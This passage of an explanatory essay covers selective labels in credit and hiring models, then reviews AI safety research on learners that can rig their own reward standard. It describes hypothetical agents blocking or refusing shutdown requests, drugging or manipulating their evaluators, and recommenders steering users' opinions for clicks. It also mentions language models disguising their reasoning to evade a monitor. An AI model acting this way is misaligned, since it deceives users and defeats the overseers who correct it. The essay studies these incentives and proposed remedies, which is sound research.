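Selective labels harmed the evaluation of models more than their training. In another simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues retrained a model over 500 rounds of applicants on the loans it had approved. When they tested it on approved applicants, the bad rate, or share of chosen loans that default, was 1.4%. On new applicants from the whole population, it was about 21%. Testing on approved applicants understated the risk because it is much easier to choose the safest people from a group that has already passed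 one screening than from everyone who applies.

Their remedy, Bayesian evaluation, tests a new model on approved and rejected applicants together. It assigns each rejected applicant a random outcome, using an earlier model's estimate of the probability of default, then scores the new model and averages the scores over many repetitions. On Monedo's loans, the typical error in estimating a model's AUC fell from .1234 to .0111, and the error in its estimated bad rate fell from .0356 to .0130.

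This comes close to letting the learner determine the standard used to evaluate it. If the model under test also supplied the probabilities for the rejected applicants, the test could not reveal errors in its risk estimates for them. Using an earlier model's scores reduces this danger, but the two models may share errors because both learned from approved loans. In the simulations, even badly distorted probabilities gave better estimates than leaving out the rejected applicants, but only the random loans could show how large the remaining error was.

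Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training was worth $2.97 per loan and better evaluation $29.27, assuming an average loan of $375 and that the lender loses half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. The second figure is for a lender that uses the evaluation to choose what share of applicants to approve. It conflicts with their result that better evaluation adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. They also took the loan sizes and interest rates from US market statistics instead of Monedo's accounts. But even $21 is about seven times the gain from better training, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

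The 2019 study, which used the same loans, shows how testing on approved loans misleads a lender that is choosing between models. Kozodoi and colleagues ranked 28 versions of self-labelling by their AUC on approved loans and again by their AUC on the random ones. The two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.0009). On approved loans, labelling all rejected applicants as bad had a slightly higher AUC than ignoring them (.7332 against .7297), but on the random loans its AUC was much lower (.6797 against .8007). The study also proposed a measure that needs no outcomes for rejected applicants. It counts how many known defaulters and known repayers drop out of the approved group after reject inference, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking on the random loans. The measure would help a lender with no random sample, though it would still often pick the wrong model.

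### When everyone would repay

A lender could also skip the guessing and simply retrain on the loans it has made. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this can go as wrong as the model permits, even if the applicants never change. In their example, every applicant would repay. The only feature, *x*, is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum *B*, and it estimates the probability of repayment as

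σ(θ*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)).

The lender approves an applicant if θ*x* is at least 0, which makes the estimate at least one half.

If the lender could see every outcome, the model's average loss would be

0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this curve is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is never below one half in the permitted range, the loss always rises with θ, and the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then gets an estimate of exactly one half, and the lender approves them all.

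Now suppose the lender starts with θ slightly above 0. It approves only the 10% of applicants with *x* = +1. They all repay, so the loss on its records is ln(1 + e^(−θ)). This loss keeps falling as θ grows, so a single retraining moves θ to *B*. If *B* is 5, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the approved group and 0.7% for everyone else, although the rejected applicants would all have repaid too. Later retraining leaves θ at *B*, because the lender still sees only loans to the approved group, which are all repaid.

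The proof uses a deliberately crude model with only one adjustable number. A model with a second, for the overall repayment rate, could at least represent the fact that everyone repays. So the proof rules out a general guarantee for retraining on accepted cases, but it does not show how often real lenders reach such extremes.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to plan for the worst plausible outcome. The lender uses real labels for approved applicants. For each rejected applicant it sets a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the probability of repayment. The expected loss changes in a straight line with that probability, so the worst case is always at one of the two limits. They replace the unknown loss with a smooth formula that is always somewhat above the worst case:

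(loss if the applicant defaults) + ln(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)),

where Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus the loss if the applicant defaults.

Suppose the lender in the example knows nothing about the rejected 90%, so that *l* is 0 and *u* is 1. The total loss is then lowest at θ ≈ 0.105 instead of at *B*, and the estimates for the two groups are about 53% and 47%. These estimates are far less extreme, but the rejected group's 47% is still below the threshold, so the lender keeps rejecting nine applicants in ten. If it could rule out a repayment rate below 12% for the rejected group, the lowest point would move to θ = 0 and everyone in that group would get a loan. Planning for the worst case can limit the damage from missing outcomes, but a lender may need to know something about the rejected group before any of its decisions change.

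A lender can estimate a range for a rejected applicant's repayment probability if it knows how quickly that probability can change between similar applicants. Suppose people with a credit score of 600 repay 90% of the time, and the probability changes by at most one percentage point for every five points of score. Someone with a score of 570 would then have a repayment probability between 84% and 96%. In simulations based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this approach came closer to the model that full information would produce than four other methods that also worked without the missing outcomes.

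But in those main tests the lender had the correct limit. It cannot learn that limit from approved loans alone, because two repayment curves can agree everywhere above the threshold and differ completely below it. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest estimating the limit by asking experts or approving some applicants at random. In their simulation the true limit was 0.15, and cautious estimates from 200, 2,000 and 10,000 random approvals were 0.457, 0.287 and 0.207. With the estimate from 2,000 approvals, the method's final loss was only 0.001 higher than with the correct limit. So a modest experiment may be enough, but the lender still needs some information about applicants below the threshold.

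### Algorithms that approve in order to learn

A few random loans will show how a lender's model performs, but the lender learns little from most of them. Pacchiano and colleagues, who call lending under selective labels the "bank loan problem", propose a more selective way to explore. Their algorithm, PLOT (for "pseudo-label optimism"), takes some of the applicants the current model would reject and temporarily adds them to the training data as if they had repaid. It then retrains a copy of the model and approves those applicants if the copy predicts repayment. An invented repayment can change the prediction when the lender has few records of similar people, but has almost no effect when hundreds of similar people have defaulted.

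Unlike self-labelling, PLOT uses an invented outcome only to decide whether to seek a real one. If the invented outcome was too optimistic, the loan defaults and the true label replaces the invented one in the data. Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT over 2,000 rounds of 32 cases, with five runs on each of three datasets. It matched or beat a greedy policy, epsilon-greedy and a neural-network version of upper confidence bounds. Among cases the current model would have rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to approve a good one as a bad one. The datasets covered people's incomes, responses to a bank's marketing, and images of handwritten digits, but none contained loans.

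In *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test, with 25 runs per method on four datasets, two of them about consumer credit. PLOT now only tied with the neural-network method on the digits and on the credit-card data. They attribute much of PLOT's difficulty to its random choice of candidates. Their own algorithm, AdOpt, picks candidates with a second classifier, trained on a version of the data in which past approvals and new applicants look as alike as possible. AdOpt had significantly lower regret than PLOT on all four datasets.

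The second classifier would lose money if it approved loans on its own. On the income data, where earning over $50,000 stood in for repaying, it found 83% of the good cases, compared with 59% for an ordinary model. But only 31% of the cases it approved were good, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. If each good case gains 1 and each bad case loses 1, it would lose 0.38 per approval on average. AdOpt avoids most of that loss by using the classifier only to pick candidates, which must then pass PLOT's test.

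Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting*, point out that traditional lending is a greedy policy. They compared it with Thompson sampling and with a method that weighs the expected cost of each loan against the information it would give. Both did better than the greedy policy in simulations where repayment followed the type of formula the lender was fitting. In more complicated simulated markets, the lender's simple model became the main limitation. A model that assumes the wrong type of formula may not be able to use the better data that exploration brings in.

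### Interviewing to find out

Hiring poses the same problem, because a firm learns how well applicants do only if it interviews them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large US company, which rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. They trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, updating both after every 100 applicants. The first was a conventional supervised model that picked the applicants most likely to be hired. The second used upper confidence bounds, which added a bonus to the scores of applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in its training data.

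Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the company's recruiters chose to interview, 4.2% of those the conventional model chose and 24.3% of those the exploring model chose. The company hired 10% of the recruiters' choices. Li and colleagues estimate that it would have hired 27% of the exploring model's choices, almost three times the recruiters' rate, and 32% of the conventional model's. An exploring model without access to race, ethnicity or gender also chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

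The study used past records, so neither algorithm chose who was interviewed. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, the model could learn from only those five. Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates by weighting the outcomes of real interviewees to represent each algorithm's choices, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random. They had some evidence for this assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants selected by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those selected by lenient ones. If recruiters had been spotting hidden strengths, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better.

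An applicant counted as a success if the company hired them, so the same managers' preferences determined every method's score. The exploring model found applicants those managers wanted and the recruiters had missed, without changing what the managers looked for, which makes it a fairly clear case of exploration. If the managers misjudged some groups, though, better data about their decisions would not correct their errors. Among the few hires with later performance records, high scores from the algorithms seemed to go with better ratings and more promotions than high scores from a model of the recruiters' choices did, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

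### Who pays for the experiment?

A lender that explores usually loses money at first. Under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit estimates, a lender would lose about $80 per loan on a sample in which 66% of borrowers default, or about $158,000 on all 1,967 loans. Borrowers can be harmed too. About 1,300 people in Monedo's random sample fell three months behind, some 530 more than in an equally large group of its ordinary borrowers. A default can bring collection calls and fees, and it can damage a credit record that other lenders will consult for years. By contrast, an applicant who does badly in an exploratory interview loses an afternoon, although someone else may have missed out on the interview slot.

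Critics can object that the lender makes loans it expects to fail, while most of the benefit goes to its later profits and to future applicants. A borrower who agrees to a loan has not necessarily agreed to take part in an experiment, and probably assumes from the approval that the lender thinks they can afford it. Exploration can also concentrate the risk. Random approval spreads it across all applicants, but a method that favours unfamiliar cases will approve more people from groups with few records. In the hiring study, Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of all applicants but nearly a quarter of those the exploring model chose. A similar shift in lending would give such a group more loans, but quite possibly more defaults too.

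One reason to explore is that rejection also harms people, and those people don't show up in the lender's accounts. If a lender wrongly believes that a group is risky, the group's reliable members lose access to credit for as long as the belief lasts. Greedy lending may never correct the belief, while a trial, like the 100 loans to the newly self-employed in the earlier example, could correct it with a limited number of defaults. Many of the trial borrowers would also benefit, since they would get and repay loans that they could not otherwise have had.

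The argument for exploring is strong when a group's low estimated repayment rate is based on only a few records and a default would do little lasting harm. It is weak when the lender already has good evidence of high risk, or when a default could leave someone without their home. The published experiments do little to settle when exploring is justified, because they measure regret or profit for the lender. Valdrighi and colleagues leave for future work the question of how deploying worse models to gather data harms society.

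Lenders can limit the harm, but most ways of doing so also limit what they learn. Smaller trial loans reduce the damage from a default, but show only how people repay small loans. Forgiving the debt after a default protects the borrower, but borrowers who know about it in advance may have less reason to repay. Testing only applicants just below the threshold leads to fewer defaults, but reveals little about those far below it. Reject inference avoids all these risks to borrowers, but as Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge, the lender has to keep data about people it turned away, which raises questions of privacy.

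### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and filtering job applications, so both the lender and the hiring algorithm would fall under the Act.

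The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for lending and hiring systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender's actual deadline depends on that amendment.

Article 15(4) does not name particular remedies, and it neither requires nor forbids experimental loans. A lender might argue that reject inference is enough mitigation. The Monedo results suggest that a regulator should ask how the lender knows its guesses are accurate, since several common methods barely helped and one did serious harm. The rule on feedback loops covers only models that keep learning, so it would not apply to a model trained once on approved loans and never updated, even though that model could have the same blind spots from its first day in use. Article 10 is more relevant to such a model because it requires training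 and test data to be sufficiently representative.

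## Can a mathematical test separate learning the standard from choosing it?

In the lending and hiring experiments, the standard was fixed before the learner began. A loan was good if the borrower repaid it, and the learner only had to find out who would repay. Some learners also have to find out the standard. A household robot might ask its owner whether to tidy the kitchen or cook dinner, then earn its reward by doing whichever task the owner names. The informal check of scoring new results under the old rules does not work here, because the robot starts without any rules.

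*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes two mathematical tests for learners that learn their reward function while trying to earn reward. If such a learner's actions affect the answers it gets, it may prefer actions that lead to a standard that is easy to meet. The stronger test requires that the standard depend only on facts the learner cannot change. The weaker test requires only that the learner be unable to change the standard it expects to end up with.

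### A child asks a parent

A child is choosing between two careers. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the right career is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine, because medicine is harder. The child asks either its mother or its father which career is right, and that parent's answer is final. These rules stay the same, but what the child believes about its parents makes a large difference.

Suppose the child believes that its parents always agree, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. Asking either parent then reveals an answer that was already settled, so the process is *uninfluenceable*.

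Now suppose the child thinks each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, so each of the four combinations of answers has a 25% probability. The process is then *unriggable*, because the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But it is still influenceable, because half the time the parents would give different answers, and then the child's choice of parent determines its career.

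Finally, suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It asks its mother and collects 10. This process is *riggable*. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it is hardly learning at all, because the child picks its career by picking whom to ask.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, suggests a comparison with drug trials. A drug that helps half of patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, although it affects every patient. Likewise, the learner's choices have no average effect on the standard in an unriggable process, and no effect even in individual cases in an uninfluenceable one.

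### The definitions

Let *h* be the complete record of what the learner did and saw. A learning process is any rule that turns this record into probabilities for the possible standards, written P(*R* | *h*) for a standard *R*. The learner also has a prior, which gives a starting probability for each world *μ* it might be in. In the example, a world is a pair of answers the parents would give.

The process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule P(*R* | *μ*), linking worlds to standards, such that for every *R* and *h*

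P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*), summed over all worlds *μ*.

The learner works out which world it is in, and the world determines the standard. When the parents agree, the standard is "banker" in one world and "doctor" in the other.

When the parents' answers are independent, no such rule exists. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child that hears "banker" from its mother can't rule out this world but is certain that banking is right, so the rule would have to link this world to banking. By the same reasoning, the rule would also have to link it to medicine, because the child could have asked its father and heard "doctor".

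The definition of unriggable uses an average standard, *e*(*h*), which weights each standard by its probability after the record *h*. A child that is undecided between the careers has the average standard ½*R*_B + ½*R*_D, where *R*_B is the banker's reward function and *R*_D the doctor's. The process is unriggable if, from any point *g* in the interaction, the expected value

Σ P(*h* | *g*, *π*) *e*(*h*), summed over all complete records *h*,

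is the same for every policy *π* the learner might follow.

Every uninfluenceable process passes this weaker test because it learns in a Bayesian way. The average of the beliefs a Bayesian learner might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by their probability, must equal its current belief. Suppose the parents agree, and the child starts with a 50% belief that they want a banker rather than a doctor. The child can search their desk for a banking brochure. They certainly have one if they want a banker, and have one with probability 25% if they want a doctor. The child finds a brochure with probability 62.5%, and its belief in banking then rises to 80%. Otherwise its belief falls to zero. The average belief after the search is 0.625 × 80% = 50%, the same as before.

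So the child can choose a search that will probably strengthen its belief in banking, but the less likely result would weaken that belief enough to make the expected change zero. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. In an unriggable process, the average standard is a martingale whatever the learner does, so the learner cannot expect to move it in a chosen direction.

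Armstrong's introduction to the paper *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates the difference with a coin. A learner will get one standard if a tossed coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. Looking at the coin is exploration, which removes the learner's uncertainty but leaves the expected probability of heads at one half. Turning the coin to heads is evaluator shaping, which also removes the uncertainty but changes the expected probability to one. The definitions therefore give the working hypothesis a mathematical form.

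### How close are the two tests?

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average standard after every record and the same probabilities for everything the learner might observe. However, the second process may need a different set of possible worlds.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (Armstrong, 2021) explains this with an imagined ghost that has already decided which career is right and takes over whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, just as when the parents' answers are independent. With the ghost, however, the answer depends only on the ghost's decision, so the process is uninfluenceable. The child's observations cannot distinguish this case from the one with independent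 answers.

They can differ once the child gets extra information. Suppose it finds its father's diary and now thinks he is 80% likely to say "banker", while its mother is still at 50%. If the parents' answers are independent, the child can raise its chance of becoming a banker by asking its father, so the process is now riggable. If it finds the ghost's diary instead, the probability changes equally for both parents, so it still doesn't matter which one the child asks. Armstrong concludes that a process which is unriggable but influenceable depends on a coincidence that new information will usually destroy. The formal definition covers every point in the interaction, so strictly speaking, a process that includes such a diary was riggable from the start.

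### Paying for an easier standard

A riggable process can lead a learner to accept a sure loss under every standard it might have. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking its mother loses it 1 point. Under the banker's standard, asking its father would be worth 10 and asking its mother 9. Under the doctor's standard, asking its father would be worth 1 and asking its mother 0. Asking its father is better by either standard. But a child that maximises its final reward asks its mother, because that earns it 9 by the banker's standard, while asking its father would earn it only 1 by the doctor's.

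Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, while keeping the rules that select among them, so that the best policy does. In the original example, where neither question carried a penalty, the child loses nothing by asking its mother, but adding a penalty of 1 to that question is enough to produce the sacrifice.

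People who monitor a learner can therefore look for sacrifices that no version of its goal could justify. If the learner makes them regularly, it is probably doing so to choose the goal. Finding none is weak evidence that the learning process can't be rigged, since a riggable process may not produce such sacrifices under the rewards actually in use.

### What the learners did in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. If someone put a reward function in an envelope an hour ago and tells a learner to maximise it, the learner can find out what the function is but can't change it. If the learner is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own function. Their method is to tell the learner to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody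 had switched the learner on. The learner can still put its own function in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

To apply this in general, the designers choose a default policy *π*₀. For each world, they define the standard by what would have happened if the learner had followed that policy:

P(*R* | *μ*) = Σ P(*h* | *π*₀, *μ*) P(*R* | *h*), summed over all complete records *h*.

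Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what the learner really does, so the process is uninfluenceable.

The experiments compared this counterfactual learner with an ordinary one on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the start and the mother is two squares east. Money is one square north and a stethoscope is one square south. The money is worth 10 by the banker's standard, the stethoscope is worth 1 by the doctor's, and every move loses the learner 0.1. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the first answer settles the standard. A learner that asks nobody stays undecided and gets half of each reward. The counterfactual learner's default policy was to walk east to the mother, so its standard was always whatever she would say.

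Both learners used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. Armstrong and colleagues trained them 1,000 times for each set of beliefs. The table gives the value of the learned policies.

| What the learner believes | Ordinary learner's policy | Its own score | Its score by the mother's standard | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
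| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Ask mother, take money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Ask nobody, take money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Ask father, obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree | Ask father, obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner can predict exactly what its mother will say but still goes to ask her, because its standard changes only when it gets the answer. It takes five moves to reach money that was one move away, while the counterfactual learner goes straight to the money.

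In the second case, the ordinary learner knows that both parents want a doctor, and avoids asking them. Until it asks, the money still counts for half of 10, so it scores 4.9 after one move. By the standard either parent would have given it, it scores -0.1, because the money counts for nothing and the move takes off 0.1. Armstrong's introduction describes similar behaviour in a learner that must accept an informant's answer once it is 99% sure that the informant is honest. If it is already 98% sure and expects an answer it would find hard to satisfy, it does best to stop checking the informant's honesty.

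In the third case, the ordinary learner asks the nearer parent, its father, and by its own calculation gets 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. By the mother's standard, it gets those amounts only when the parents agree. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its average over all four worlds is 2.45. The counterfactual learner walks the extra distance to the mother and averages 5.0.

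When the parents always agree, the two learners do the same thing, and asking a parent is ordinary exploration. Taking the money without asking would be worth 4.9, while asking the father first is worth 5.2, because knowing which object to fetch adds 0.5 and the two extra moves subtract 0.2.

These results illustrate the definitions and don't show how often real systems behave this way. The 2.45 figure depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as correct. If the default policy had led to the father, the ordinary learner would have been right to ask him. The refusal to ask is more informative, because in that case both parents would have given the same answer.

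### The price of a counterfactual standard

The default policy determines whose answer counts, so the construction moves the choice of standard from the learner to its designers. That is usually an improvement, but the designers still have to choose well.

The learner must also estimate something that may never happen. On the grid, it can walk over to the mother and hear what she says. But if its standard is what people would have written had they never switched it on, no action will let it observe the answer. Similarly, a lender can only infer whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

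Another drawback is that the standard leaves out anything people learn from the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences change over time. One of them, which closely resembles the counterfactual standard, scores the system by the preferences users would have had if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues object that such a system gives up the chance to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

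An assistant with no control over the standard it is judged by may still change people in ways they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. If an AI assistant encourages him to become a poet, he will hate the life. An assistant judged by the preferences he would have had without it should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The standard is his original ambition, which the assistant cannot change, but the assistant has turned him into someone who rejects that ambition.

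A stricter alternative forbids the system from changing how anyone's preferences develop. Under that rule, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider.

### Behaviour that passes the tests

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how weak the test for unriggability is. A coin toss decides which side the learner plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the learner may press a button that changes its goal to a win for the opposing side. Whether or not it presses, the probability that its goal will be a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the learner presses the button and then plays to lose, which is the reverse of what its designers wanted.

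A learner can also pass the weaker test by making up its own answer. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post that introduced the stronger property, describes learners that pick a standard at random because the real learning process is slow or incomplete. Suppose a child thinks both careers equally likely to be right and has no way to ask. If it becomes a banker, it has an even chance of earning 10, for an average of 5. If it instead tosses a coin and adopts the result as its standard, it gets 10 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 5.5. The toss doesn't change the average standard, so the process is unriggable, though the child has learned nothing about which career is right.

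Both of these processes fail the stronger test on any natural description of the facts, but a strange enough description lets the chess game pass. Suppose a ghost has already decided which colour ought to win, and makes the coin land so that the learner gets that goal whether or not it presses the button. If the ghost favours white, the coin lands heads (for white) when the learner leaves the button alone and tails when it presses. Everything the learner can observe has the same probability as before. Its goal now depends only on the ghost, so the process is uninfluenceable. The learner still does best to press, because it then plays the side that is supposed to lose. The button now reverses the learner's side instead of its goal, but the moves on the board are the same as in the original game.

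So we cannot tell from a learner's behaviour alone whether its learning process is uninfluenceable. Someone also has to judge which description of the world is right, in particular whether the coin falls independently of the button. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, saying that their tests apply to the learning process and not to the resulting behaviour.

A process can also be uninfluenceable under a natural description and still reward manipulation. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman imagines a learner whose reward is the amount its human teacher smiles. The learner cannot affect the choice of this reward function, so it passes the test, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Holtman still sees some value in the property, but considers the mathematical route "most likely a dead end" unless researchers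 add constraints that protect the teacher's mind. Evaluator shaping includes changes to the evaluator as well as to the standard, and on that definition uninfluenceability covers only half the problem. One could reply that smiling was a bad standard and that the tests were never meant to detect bad standards, but the learner would still have a reason to change the evaluator.

### Whose beliefs count?

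The child's rules for learning stayed the same, but whether the process was uninfluenceable, merely unriggable or riggable depended on what the child believed about its parents. The result can therefore depend on who applies the test. Suppose a robot is sure that the parents agree, while its designers know that they often don't. Under the robot's prior, asking the nearer parent reveals what both parents want, but under the designers' prior, the layout of the house can determine the robot's career.

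In May 2020 Armstrong and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed how well a good prior protects against rigging. Shah gave the example of assistance games, in which a machine helps a person maximise a reward function that only the person knows. Shah argued that because this function is fixed from the start, a machine that plays optimally must treat it as a fact to discover, and so cannot rig the learning process relative to the game's own prior.

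In his reply, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), Armstrong argues that some processes look like Bayesian learning but are not. For example, a machine might start undecided between giving people cake and giving them death, and update on whatever its programmer says. If it can trick or bribe the programmer into saying "death", the process is riggable.

Honest Bayesian learning can also go wrong. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked today, but would want more after being forced to take some. A machine that assumes people always know and report what they want might explain both answers by concluding that this person wants heroin only if someone forces it on them before asking. The machine's best policy is then to force it on them first, and under its own prior this isn't rigging. Shah agreed that a bad prior or a bad update rule can be dangerous,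 and maintained only that the danger wouldn't come from rigging.

The two positions are compatible, and together they limit what the tests can do. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020), Armstrong argues that the hard part is the rule for updating, because facts about behaviour don't reveal preferences without further assumptions. He contrasts the heroin example with one in which a machine gently persuades someone to try strawberries and they come to love them. Hardly anyone would object, although the machine has again led a person to want something they had refused. Telling these cases apart requires a judgement about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, and neither definition contains one.

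### Standards that people can correct

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. If the household robot's owner can change its goal after watching it work, the new goal depends on what the owner sees, which the robot's actions affect. To avoid this, the designers would have to specify everything in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

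Most people would want to keep the power to correct a mistake. Bank supervisors, for example, can revise the definition of default after seeing how lenders exploit it. The definition is riggable because lenders can influence what supervisors see, but a definition that nobody could revise would probably be worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

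Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead leaves people free to change the goal and removes the learner's reason to resist. In Hudson's example, a robot has to reach a target by crossing a square that may trigger a request to shut down. It can refuse the request, or make a detour to press a button that blocks all requests. Suppose the robot values going directly and refusing at 10, the detour at 9, and going directly and accepting at 5, because it may never arrive. If the designers forbid refusal, the robot takes the detour. If they reward it for shutting down, it may trigger requests on purpose.

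Hudson's solution is to let the robot refuse at no cost, but to reward every action as if the robot were going to refuse. The reward for a base action *a* is

*Q*(*a*, refuse) + *δ* if the robot accepts updates, and *Q*(*a*, refuse) if it doesn't,

where *Q* is the predicted value under the original goal and *δ* is a small bonus. The robot considers only this immediate reward. With a bonus of 0.1, going directly and accepting is worth 10.1, going directly and refusing 10, and the detour at most 9.1. The robot therefore goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if the request comes.

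Hudson proves that this works, with no loss of performance under certain conditions, for any goal that doesn't place value on its own survival. The method does not discourage the robot from blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the robot, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that interference always has some downside. In experiments on grids, the method produced the intended behaviour. A version written into the prompts of language models greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down.

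Under the definition in *Pitfalls*, this kind of robot still has a riggable goal, because its actions can affect which corrections people make. But it has nothing to gain from steering those corrections, because its reward is calculated as if it had refused them all. A learner with a riggable goal can move its own standard, but it may have no instrumental control incentive, meaning no reason to move the standard for the sake of reward.

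## Does the learner gain by knowing the standard or by controlling it?

To find out whether a learner would gain by changing its standard, its designers can trace how its decisions lead to reward. They can use causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what, to distinguish a learner that earns more reward by knowing a fact from one that earns more by changing it.

### A recommender in five nodes

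*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user and earns its reward from clicks. The diagram of this example has five nodes. A square stands for the choice of posts, a diamond stands for the clicks, and three circles stand for the user's original opinions, the algorithm's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.

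Arrows run from causes to effects. The original opinions affect both the model and the later opinions. The posts affect the later opinions, and both affect the clicks. The last arrow, from the model to the decision, shows that the algorithm can use the model when it chooses.

A variable has value of information if the learner could get more reward, on average, by knowing it before deciding. To test for this, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision and treat the decision and everything else the learner observes as known. We then look for an open route from the variable to the reward, following arrows in either direction. A known node closes any route through it, unless two arrows on the route point into that node. A node with two such arrows closes the route only if neither it nor anything it affects is known. If every route is closed, the variable has no value of information.

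The user's original opinions pass this test because an open route runs from them through the later opinions to the clicks. The algorithm has only an approximate model of the original opinions, so knowing the real ones could help it choose. The model also passes, because it is evidence about the original opinions. If the algorithm could see those opinions directly, the model would add no information and have no value.

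The instrumental control incentive concerns variables that the decision can change. Let *X* be such a variable. The learner has this incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some other decision *d* such that

E[reward if *X* alone were as *d* would have left it] ≠ E[reward].

Suppose a user with mild opinions clicks on 10% of political posts and 30% of other posts, while a user with strong opinions clicks on 50% of political posts and 20% of other posts. Political posts make opinions strong, and other posts leave them mild. The algorithm does best by showing political posts, which the user then clicks on 50% of the time. If the user's opinions had stayed mild, the click rate on those posts would be 10%. So the algorithm gets more clicks because it changes the user's opinions.

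On the diagram, this incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions and the model don't. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses a chess program to explain why the decision must be able to affect the variable. The program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but if no move can bring that about, the benefit doesn't affect how it plays.

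With a single decision, no variable can pass both the test for value of information and the test for control, because the first applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect and the second only to variables that it can. The user's opinions appear twice in the diagram because the algorithm can find out what they were before the decision and change what they become afterwards.

### Removing the reason to manipulate

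Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks, using a separate model of the user's preferences. The user's later opinions then don't affect the reward, so the algorithm gains nothing by changing them. It still gains by showing posts that the model predicts the user will like. But the predictions must be based on the user's original opinions. A model trained on people who have already read a run of political posts would bring back the incentive to change the user's opinions.

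If the predicted clicks depend on the user only through a model that the algorithm can already see, the user's real opinions cannot affect the new reward. The algorithm then has no reason to manipulate the user, but it also has no reason to find out what the user thinks, so someone else has to keep the model accurate. The posts may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, which the incentive criterion does not count.

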